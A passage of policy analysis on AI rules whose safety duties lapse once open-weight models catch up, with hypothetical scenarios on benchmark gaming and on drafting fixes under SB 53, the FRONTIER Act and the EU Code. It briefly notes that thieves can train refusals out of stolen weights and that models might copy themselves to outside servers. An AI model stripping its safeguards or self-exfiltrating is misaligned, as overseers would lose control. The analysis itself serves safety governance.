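In Weitzman's model, a factory manager who does well faces a harder target afterward. Under an open-indexed threshold, a strong open release raises the threshold and makes the rule easier for every firm with a closed model just below the new level. The manager therefore has an incentive to understate the factory's capability, while the closed developer benefits from exaggerating how capable open models are.

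### Passing a fixed danger level

Imagine a test on which a score of 100 means that a model could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. Open and closed models both improve steadily by 20 points a year, and the best open model stays six months, or 10 points, behind the best closed one.

| Date | Best open model | Best closed model | Dangerous closed models that owe nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
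| January 2027 | 80 | 90 | None |
| July 2027 | 90 | 100 | None |
| January 2028 | 100 | 110 | None |
| July 2028 | 110 | 120 | Those scoring from 100 to 109 |
| January 2029 | 120 | 130 | Those scoring from 100 to 119 |

The first dangerous closed model appears in July 2027. Its developer owes the duty for about six months, until open models surpass it.

The threshold matches the danger level only in January 2028. Before that, the duty applies to some closed models that are too weak to be dangerous. Afterwards, it exempts some dangerous ones, and the exempt range widens every month. A fixed threshold at 100 would separate the dangerous models from the others on every date.

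Supporters can reply with the availability argument, since by July 2028 anyone can download a model that scores 110. Even where that argument works, the threshold no longer measures danger. An exempt model in 2029 could be harmless or well past the danger level, so a customer or minister would be wrong to take "exempt" to mean "safe".

The danger level could also change. Tse and colleagues judge a model's risk partly by society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm. The same model might be unacceptable one year and tolerable a few years later, once DNA suppliers screen their orders and software companies have fixed more of the vulnerabilities in their products. Open models can help build this resilience. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself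 when OpenAI's model broke in.

The open-indexed threshold would stay at the danger level after January 2028 only if defences improved exactly as fast as open models. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI doubts that defenders can keep up. He told reporters that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

### How much stays covered

The duty applies to closed models that score between the open frontier and the overall frontier. The width of that band is

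rate of progress × open lag.

When scores rise by 20 points a year, a six-month lag gives a band of 10 points. The next table starts from the same position in January 2027 and shows what happens over two years if the lag shrinks steadily, stays the same or grows steadily. In each case, the best closed model scores 130 at the end.

| Lag in January 2029 | Closed models under the duty | Dangerous closed models that owe nothing | When the threshold passes 100 |
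|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 125 to 130 | 100 to 124 | November 2027 |
| 6 months | 120 to 130 | 100 to 119 | January 2028 |
| 12 months | 110 to 130 | 100 to 109 | May 2028 |

The lag greatly affects how many models the rule covers, but has much less effect on when the threshold passes the danger level. If the lag doubles, the threshold passes that level only four months later than if the lag stays the same. As long as open models keep improving, the threshold will eventually pass any fixed level.

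The first row may be closest to recent experience, at least for hacking, where UK AISI found that the lag had shrunk since early 2025. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the institute warned that open models' growing abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

A short lag also makes slow investments harder to justify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that some important security measures, such as protecting facilities and the hardware supply, would probably take years. No single model would stay under the duty that long. A firm that always has a model ahead of the open frontier would still need the measures, but a firm that gets ahead only occasionally might reasonably expect each duty to end before the work was finished.

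Closed developers may also shorten the lag unintentionally. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's closed model Fable, which means using Fable's best answers to train Kimi K3. If open-weight developers can catch up this way, every closed launch helps raise the threshold that will later exempt it. A firm is unlikely to train its own competitors on purpose to save on compliance, but the rule would still reward one that did little to stop the copying, because its duties would end sooner.

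### Small increases that compound

Each rise in the threshold may seem too small to worry about. Suppose a release is acceptable if it adds no more than 2 per cent to the total risk from AI. If ten developers each make four such releases a year, the total risk is multiplied by

1.02⁴⁰ ≈ 2.2.

Risk has more than doubled in a year, even though every release was acceptable. After a second year like this, it would be nearly five times its original level. If a regulator instead compared every release with the risk level at the start of the first year, and allowed a total increase of 50 per cent, it would stop the 21st release.

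These numbers show how the increases compound and are not a forecast. Most open models are weaker than the best one, so they probably add little to deliberate misuse. If only each new best model added 2 per cent, and one appeared every 82 days, risk would grow by about 9 per cent a year. The count of 40 is more reasonable for accidents, because a better model elsewhere does not prevent them.

A limit on the risk each release adds is also easy to get round. A developer with a model that would add 10 per cent could publish five intermediate versions that add 2 per cent each, and would reach the same level of risk.

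Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, trace the problem to the choice of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so each new model can look safe even as total risk becomes unacceptable. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applies. They want developers to state which baseline they use, disclose more about what makes their models risky, and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes too high.

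A threshold that follows the best open-weight model builds a post-AI baseline into the rule. This baseline is narrower than the ones some companies use because it excludes rivals' closed models, but it also rises as models improve.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls the gradual build-up "risk creep". It also sees problems with a fixed baseline, since a developer that kept to 2023 standards could fall behind less careful rivals, and the dangers in the world change for reasons unrelated to AI. The Forum did not choose between a fixed and a moving baseline. Its worry about falling behind applies mainly to voluntary policies, because a law would hold every firm it covers to the same standard, though foreign firms might still escape it.

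Two later papers repeat the warning. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that many companies compare the hacking ability of new models with that of earlier AI systems. It favors a comparison with what people can do without AI, because the current practice can encourage "a gradual normalization of intolerable risks". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the problem of measuring risk in a way that would reveal a build-up across the whole industry. Both papers draw on Alaga and Chen, so they don't independently confirm the warning, and neither measures how much risk has built up so far.

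Ziosi and colleagues also describe how other industries set their standards. Under a European transport principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Like an open-indexed threshold, this standard moves in only one direction, but it gets stricter as trains get safer, whereas an open-indexed threshold compares capability and gets looser as open models get stronger. American aviation regulators use an absolute limit, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, however badly other manufacturers' aircraft perform.

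### Sudden jumps and slow drift

Williams and colleagues describe two ways that comparisons with competitors could erode safety. In one, a single developer abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid a disadvantage. In the other, many companies make small cuts to their safeguards that each seem reasonable, and nobody notices the total.

Requirements would change faster under an automatic threshold than under the company clauses. Suppose the best open model scores 100 and the best closed one 120, and a developer then publishes the weights of a model that scores 118. Every closed model scoring from 100 to 117 becomes exempt that day. Under its clause, OpenAI would first have to meet several conditions, including giving public notice, which would give outsiders a chance to object.

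Such a jump might not need a developer's consent. A thief could copy the best closed model and post its weights for public download. On a literal reading of Commitment 6 of the EU Code, this security failure at one firm would end every signatory's duty to secure any weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed thefts of model weights were known as of December 2025.

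So far, the best open-weight model seems to have improved gradually, with most new leaders only slightly ahead of the last. A release like that would exempt a few closed models at most, probably old or minor ones. A sudden jump would make headlines, and a legislature might respond. If the threshold rises gradually, officials may never feel they have to act, even though it ends up just as high.

### Whether the release or the rule adds the risk

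Defenders of an open-indexed threshold can correctly answer that the added risk comes from the open releases. A duty on closed models doesn't stop developers from publishing dangerous open ones, and people can misuse those whether the threshold for closed models is fixed or moving.

The rule is responsible only for what happens next, when developers of closed models drop their protections. If each of the 40 releases leads them to add another half a per cent to the total risk, the year's increase becomes

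1.025⁴⁰ ≈ 2.7

instead of 2.2. For weight security alone, where the availability argument is strongest, the extra half a per cent is probably far too high. It is more plausible if the exemption also covers deployment safeguards.

Williams and colleagues compare the problem to the case of a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a deadly cancer. Each employer can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, because the others took none. Courts in some countries would still hold every employer liable.

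The analogy fits companies that host their models, because they could still prevent the harm by all taking precautions. It fits open weights less well, because once a dangerous model is public, the other developers cannot reverse its release even if they all cooperate. The defenders' answer is therefore better for a threshold that follows the best open-weight model than for a company clause that also counts rivals' closed models.

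The answer is weakest for duties that give officials information. If the threshold also governs testing and incident reports, as it could in a rule broader than Commitment 6, developers of exempt models may stop providing them. Officials would then know less about the models in use while total risk was rising. The rule would cause that loss, because an open release does not prevent anyone from testing a closed model.

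### When neither model is better at everything

These examples treat capability as a single number, but real models have many abilities. When neither model scores higher on every test, which one is "inferior" under Commitment 6 may depend on how much each test counts.

| Model | Coding | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Open | 90 | 50 | 70 |

If the scores are weighted equally, the closed model is ahead and the duty applies. If coding counts for more than two-thirds of the total, the open model is ahead and the closed one is exempt, although it is still much better at biology. No weighting is neutral, and whoever chooses it decides whether the duty applies.

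On the stricter reading of Commitment 6, the open model has to win every test, so its chance of success falls as tests are added. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning each test, and the results are independent, its chance of winning them all is 33 per cent with five tests and 11 per cent with ten. Results on real tests tend to be correlated, so the chance would fall more slowly, but a regulator could still keep almost every closed model under the duty by adding tests.

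Kimi K3 shows how large the differences can be. It came close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in hacking and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. In an assessment published by NIST, the American standards agency, UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models best at hacking.

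### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately made the model worse at hacking by removing cyberattack material from its training data before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81. The previous Kimi had scored 33, so the new model kept most of the improvement. Moonshot says the model rivals the top American models at coding, and programming skill probably helps with hacking even when a model has seen few examples of attacks. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company announced the cut amid growing fears that more autonomous AI could make hacking much worse.

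A closed model could be slightly worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro in general but score 86 per cent on the same hacking test.

| Basis of the threshold | Kimi as released (81%) | Kimi without the cut (90.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Closed model exempt | Closed model exempt |
| Hacking ability | Duty applies | Closed model exempt |

If the threshold follows general ability, the closed developer may stop guarding a model that is better at hacking than the best general-purpose open-weight model. Moonshot's decision to hold back some hacking ability keeps the duty to guard the closed model in place only if the rule compares hacking ability separately.

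Officials would also have to decide which version of Kimi to test. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced group could make it do with further training. The missing skill may be hard to restore. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later. But Tse and colleagues point out that users can still give the model dangerous information while it is running, for instance by connecting it to a search tool. Kimi's hacking ability when skilled people use it may therefore be well above 81 per cent, and testing is the only way to find out how far above.

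The cautious estimate of an open model's capability depends on what the estimate is for. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should assume attackers will draw a lot of capability from them. If officials make the same assumption when they set the threshold, they raise the open model's score and exempt more closed models. A regulator that wants to be careful in both cases needs two estimates of the same model, a high one for the decision to publish and a low one for the threshold.

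Refusals can make a closed model look less capable than it is. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. If officials counted refusals as failures, Claude would look worse at hacking than GLM-5.2 and could be exempted from the security requirement, even though a thief who stole its weights could train the refusals away. A fair comparison needs a version of the closed model that does not refuse, and usually only its developer can provide one.

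### Scoring an open rival generously

The threshold can rise without any new release if somebody gives an existing open model a higher score. Williams and colleagues warn that a company may overestimate a rival's model and use the mistake to justify weaker safeguards, and that commercial pressure makes such a mistake more likely. The mistake affects one firm under a company clause but every firm under a common threshold. If an open model's true score is 100 but officials accept 108, closed models scoring 100 to 107 become exempt, though the open model doesn't outperform any of them.

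Officials could set the threshold too high even without bias, because it follows the highest score. Suppose ten open models all have a true score of 100, and the test is usually wrong by a few points in either direction (a standard deviation of 3). The highest of the ten measured scores will average about 104.6. The more open models there are of similar strength, the more likely one of them is to score too high by chance and set the threshold.

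Vague wording adds to the problem. Jackson and colleagues criticise company thresholds that depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significant", because people can interpret them as they like. The phrase "meaningfully different" in Google DeepMind's clause on weight security is open to the same criticism.

Commitment 6 gives providers even more leeway because it names no test, so they can look for one that suits them. Suppose a closed model is truly 5 points better than the best open one, and measured differences vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 5. A single test then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly showing the closed model to be inferior. With ten independent tests, the provider has an 82 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. The AI Office could reject the result, but it would first have to learn about the other nine tests. For a provider that wants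 an exemption, running ten tests would cost far less than publishing a better open model.

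## Ways to write the rule so that publishing does not pay

A drafter can stop a firm from escaping a duty by publishing model weights in several ways. The drawback of most of them is that firms keep paying to protect models that few people would bother to steal or misuse.

### One firm and two releases

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 70, and a model becomes seriously dangerous at 85. A firm has three closed models: a flagship that scores 100, an ageing model that scores 86 and a mid-range model that scores 80. The duties cost $20 million a year for each covered model, of which $5 million is for weight security and $15 million is for deployment safeguards. The ageing model earns only enough to cover that cost, so giving it away would cost the firm only the $5 million needed to prepare the release.

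The firm can publish the ageing model on 1 January. On 1 May a foreign developer will publish a model that scores 92, whatever the firm does, and take the ageing model's remaining customers. Under a simple open-indexed threshold, the January release frees the mid-range model from the rule four months early. That saves the firm $6.7 million, or $1.7 million after the cost of the release.

The table shows which closed models would owe duties under each design, and what the firm would gain by publishing.

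| Design | Covered on 1 February if the firm publishes | Covered on 1 August if it doesn't | Gain from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple open-indexed threshold | Flagship | Flagship | $1.7m |
| California's exclusion, with a fixed threshold | Flagship, mid-range | All three | −$5m |
| Baseline frozen at 70 | Flagship, mid-range | All three | −$5m |
| No exemption at 85 or above | Flagship | Flagship, ageing | $1.7m |
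| Firm's own releases ignored | Flagship, mid-range | Flagship | −$5m |
| Six-month wait before a model counts | Flagship, mid-range | All three | $1.7m |
| Threshold declared by officials each 1 July | Flagship, mid-range | Flagship, ageing | −$5m |
| Only weight security relaxed | Flagship; safeguards on mid-range | Flagship; safeguards on the other two | −$3.3m |
| Tests before publication | Flagship | Flagship | −$3.3m |

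### California's exclusion

SB 53 requires large developers to have plans for dealing with "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

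The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, does not count the risk from information that the public can get in a "substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A developer can disregard the risk from a chatbot repeating instructions found in a library book, but not the risk from instructions whose only other source is an open-weight model.

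The exclusion began as a concession to industry. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The exclusion's last few words keep it from widening each time somebody publishes a better model.

In the scenario, neither release changes the firm's duties under SB 53. The law covers models by training compute, and the exclusion only affects which risks the developer has to deal with. If all three models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, all three stay covered, and the firm has no reason to publish one to exempt another. It must still plan for dangers that its customers could also encounter in the free 92-point model, but this burden is modest because the law lets each developer choose its own methods and sets no standard for them.

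The exclusion has several limits:

- It applies only to information. A developer cannot use it to disregard a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack by itself, even if every method the model uses is in a textbook.
- The form of the information matters. A textbook may contain the same facts as a model's answer, but it can't look at a novice's failed experiment and suggest what went wrong.
- A narrow model, such as one trained only on protein sequences, may not be a foundation model. If so, an open release of that kind could still excuse a general model that gives out the same information.
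- Somebody could post an open model's answers on a website. The website is literally a source other than a foundation model, though a court might look at where the text came from.

### The FRONTIER Act's second test

Other lawmakers have copied California's wording. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly repeats the exclusion word for word. In Congress, a June 2026 draft largely followed the states' definition of catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of that work, also contains the exclusion. The bill's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and it went to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

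The July bill also changes the weapons part of the definition. It replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available", and the new phrase has no exception for foundation models. A developer could argue that once an open-weight model gives the same help, the help is publicly available and the risk no longer counts. On that reading, the foreign release in May would let the firm drop weapons risks from its plans for the mid-range and ageing models. A release of its own could do the same for the mid-range model in January.

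A good answer to this argument is that courts usually avoid a reading that makes other words in a law pointless. If an open model's help already counted as publicly available, the phrase "other than a foundation model" would have almost no effect where weapons are concerned. Still, the sponsors could remove the doubt by repeating the phrase. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the exclusion as covering "publicly accessible information" and leaves out that qualification, which makes it easy to miss.

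The July bill would override state laws such as SB 53, so its looser wording could replace California's stricter wording. Trahan has since proposed a revised version that, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), leaves stronger state laws in place. If so, California's wording would survive.

### Fixing the date or the danger level

A frozen baseline compares every model with the technology of a chosen date, as OpenAI does with the tools of 2021. If the best open model scores 70 on that date, the threshold stays at 70. No later open model can raise it, so the firm gains nothing by publishing one for that purpose or by delaying a launch until someone else does. If the rule exempts open-weight models, the firm can still exempt the ageing model by publishing it, but this doesn't exempt any other model.

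The objection to fixed levels is that they go out of date. If models improve by 20 points a year, even cheap ones will soon score above 70, and the rule will cover products that nobody worries about. The comparison with 2021 tools also gets harder to make, because a trial of what novices can do with those tools needs volunteers who work without the AI answers now built into search engines.

Somebody therefore has to update the threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change SB 53's definitions. Lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust them by regulation, so each update will need a new law. The FRONTIER Act would give the job to a Commerce Department official, who would review the thresholds at least every two years and would have to consider improvements in training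 efficiency. Those improvements usually call for a lower compute threshold, because they let developers build a dangerous model with fewer operations, but the official could only raise the thresholds.

A drafter who wants to keep the open-indexed threshold can instead put a ceiling on it:

threshold = the lower of *F* and *D*,

where *F* is the score of the best open-weight model and *D* is the danger level. With *D* at 85, the foreign release frees the mid-range model but not the ageing one. The firm still gains by publishing the ageing model in January. But the model it frees that way scores 80, below the danger level, so the incentive does little harm.

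This design suits deployment safeguards and testing, which can prevent harm even when a stronger open model exists. It is a poor fit for weight security, because the firm would have to protect an 86-point model from thieves who could download a 92-point one. *D* is also hard to set. Tse and colleagues base their danger levels on where people use a model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can cope, and they recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each. That may be sensible for a company, but a firm can't easily tell from such a judgement whether its next product will exceed *D*. If *D* is a clear number, the firm may aim just below it, at 84 for example.

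### Ignoring a firm's own releases

A rule can disregard any model that the firm itself published. Publishing the ageing model then doesn't exempt the mid-range one, and the firm gains nothing by releasing a model to raise the threshold. The foreign model still counts in May, so the firm keeps an incentive to wait for another developer's release.

A rule that leaves a developer's own open-weight models out of the threshold is easy to get around unless it defines "own" broadly. SB 53 treats companies as affiliates if one controls the other or the same person controls both. Under that definition, a chip maker that publishes a model with money from closed developers is not their affiliate. The rule would have to cover whoever supplied money, computing or data, and perhaps a firm that knowingly let another developer train on its model's answers. Officials would often struggle to prove that kind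 of help.

Modified copies are another problem. Within days of the January release, other developers would probably have improved the ageing model and published their own versions. If one of those versions counts toward the threshold, the firm still gets its exemption. Tse and colleagues describe methods for working out which model a copy descends from, but people can defeat them with some effort.

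The drafter also has to decide whether the release raises the threshold for other firms. If the rule ignores the release only for the publisher, two firms can each publish an ageing model and exempt the other's mid-range model. If the rule ignores it for everybody, the whole industry has to guard models weaker than one that is free to download, even though a thief could download the better model instead.

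### Making new models wait

If a new open model counts only after six months, the firm's January release raises the threshold on 1 July, and the foreign release would raise it on 1 November. The firm still gets four months of relief by publishing first, but the relief doesn't start until July. It gains nothing if it plans to replace the mid-range model before then, so the wait discourages firms from publishing a model to raise the threshold for a short-lived product. A firm with a minor product ready in late October could still hold it back for a few days until the threshold rises on 1 November.

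The wait also gives officials time to test the new model and correct an inflated score, and gives a legislature time to act before a sudden jump in the threshold takes effect. The FRONTIER Act would similarly delay any increase in its thresholds until at least 180 days after officials publish it.

It also keeps more models under the duty. With an open lag of four months and progress of 20 points a year, the range of covered scores is about 7 points wide. Adding six months widens it to about 17. The wider range is an advantage if the duty prevents accidents. If the duty is to secure weights, the firm in the scenario spends $5 million between May and November guarding two models that the foreign model has overtaken.

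### A threshold that officials declare

Officials could test open models themselves and announce the threshold. Suppose they run private tests on the foreign model and find that it scores 84 rather than 92. They set the threshold at 84, so the mid-range model becomes exempt and the ageing one stays covered. A firm can't pick a flattering benchmark, and officials can lower the threshold later if they find a mistake.

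The firm's incentive to publish depends on when officials update the threshold. If they update it every 1 July, the firm gains nothing by publishing in January, because the foreign model will count from the same day as its own. If they update it every 1 February, the January release frees the mid-range model for a full year and earns the firm $15 million after costs. Irregular dates would make such a release harder to plan.

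The United States already leaves a related decision to officials. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency must develop benchmarks for deciding which models qualify for the voluntary reviews. If officials kept a threshold private, as the White House has done with its review framework, firms would struggle to manipulate it but couldn't tell whether they were complying.

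Good tests may not be ready either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a blueprint for federal rules, warned that the blueprint's evaluations of severe risks rely on methods that do not yet exist. CAISI's assessments of Chinese models show that officials can tell which open model is ahead, but determining how dangerous each one is would be much harder. A declared threshold also brings back the lobbying that raised the export limit for computers, since firms again have somebody to persuade.

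### Relaxing weight security but not deployment safeguards

Commitment 6 of the EU Code already separates these duties. In the scenario, the foreign release ends the duty to guard the weights of the two weaker models, but the firm must keep their filters and monitoring in place. If it publishes the ageing model in January, it saves $1.7 million on security for the mid-range model, less than the $5 million it spends on the release.

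The firm's customers are among those who lose out, because the closed models still refuse some harmless requests that the foreign model accepts. But the safeguards also still prevent accidents and make misuse harder for novices.

This design leaves developers with one bad incentive, which is to publish a model once it has been overtaken. A developer can't keep filters or monitoring on weights that other people run, so publishing the model ends the developer's $15 million duty completely. Withdrawing the model from sale would also end the duty, but a firm that wants goodwill from programmers may prefer to publish.

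### Tests before publication

A developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights, so any duty on that decision has to apply beforehand. SB 53 partly does this by requiring a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and "deploy" includes letting others copy or modify the model. A large developer's report must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.

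However, SB 53 may not cover a release that raises the threshold. It requires a report for a new model or a "substantially modified" one, and an ageing model that customers have used for a year seems to be neither. The July FRONTIER Act would probably cover such a release, because it lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, though officials would write the detailed criteria.

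Neither text makes the developer wait for a response to its report, so it could publish the report and the weights at the same time. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but an order issued after release would not recover the copies already downloaded. Two other proposals in Congress go further. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe them, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before developers use or release them. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months.

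Tse and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a test for open release should include. The developer should attack its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge it by the most dangerous version that results. Auditors need full access to the weights for the same reason. The developer then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish a green model in full, but should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, for example by offering it to approved researchers first, and suspend the release of a red one. Tse and colleagues also want a lower danger threshold for open models than for hosted ones, since nobody can add safeguards after release.

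Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, then other customers got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. A rule would have to specify that a model counts towards *F* only at the last stage, when anyone can download it.

In the scenario, tests that cost another $5 million would turn the firm's gain of $1.7 million into a loss of $3.3 million. If the ageing model turned out to be yellow or red, the firm couldn't publish it freely, and the threshold would stay at 70 until May.

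Tse and colleagues recommend only light checks for open releases well below the best closed models, which would work badly alongside an open-indexed threshold. Suppose closed models reach 130 and somebody publishes an open model that scores 100. The developer might do only a simple evaluation because the model seems far enough behind the frontier, although 100 is far above the danger level of 85. The release would then exempt every closed model scoring between 70 and 99 from the rule. The framework's red lines should prevent this if developers apply them no matter how far ahead the closed models are.

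Company policies alone can't remove the incentive to publish. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a similar system, in which developers must demonstrate more safety before releasing more capable models. They point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If testing is optional, the company with the laxest test sets the threshold for everyone.

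### Small developers and foreign releases

Testing before publication is hardest on small developers. A firm with a $2 billion flagship can easily spend $5 million on tests, but a university laboratory probably can't. Lawmakers usually address this by basing duties on the developer's size. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would use three years of figures and apply its heavier duties starting at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, with outside verification only for much larger firms.

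It might be better to test only the releases that would raise an open-indexed threshold. Based on the tracking figures given earlier, this rule would exempt about 93 per cent of open releases from testing. It would miss a model that is unusually good at biology but mediocre overall, unless officials also kept a separate ranking for each danger.

Compute thresholds are a poor way to find these releases, because Epoch AI estimates that the leading open models of 2025 were trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. An American developer could publish a similar model without filing a report under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, and still raise a threshold tied to the best open-weight model.

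The foreign developer in the scenario may not have to obey these rules. A domestic law can punish a foreign company that sells in the country, but it can't stop the company from publishing a file abroad. Officials could refuse to count an open model until somebody has tested it. The threshold would then stay at 70 after 1 May, and domestic firms would keep protecting their models as if the foreign one did not exist. That is reasonable for deployment safeguards, since the foreign release doesn't make the firm's own customers safer, but it is hard to defend for weight security.

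Strict domestic tests before publication could also leave foreign developers to set the threshold alone. Chinese companies largely do so already, so this would change little. The tests would matter more if American firms regained the lead.

### The case for the simple rule on weight security

For weight security, the simple rule produces the right result on 1 May. Anyone who wants an 80-point or 86-point model for general use can download a 92-point one, so the flagship is the only one of the firm's three models still worth stealing, and the firm can move its security staff to it. With a frozen baseline, the firm would spend $10 million a year securing the two overtaken models, and more as it launched others.

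The incentive to publish is also weakest here. Publishing the ageing model four months early would cost the firm $5 million and save it $1.7 million on the mid-range model, so most of the remedies would cost more than the behaviour they prevent. If the firm published the ageing model anyway, the mid-range model really would be less worth stealing, whatever the firm's motive.

The rule also works without an agency to run it, so it avoids the delays and optimistic forecasts seen with the export limits on computers.

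Two changes would be worth the added burden. First, the comparison between open and closed models should cover each serious danger separately. Second, a firm should keep guarding a weaker model if a thief could use it to find ways around the flagship's safeguards, or if the same security stops models from copying themselves to outside servers. The AI Office could add the separate comparison to Commitment 6 by publishing a list of tests on which an open model must outperform a closed one before a provider may stop guarding the closed model. It could also require providers to report every comparison they ran, including those in which the closed model did better.
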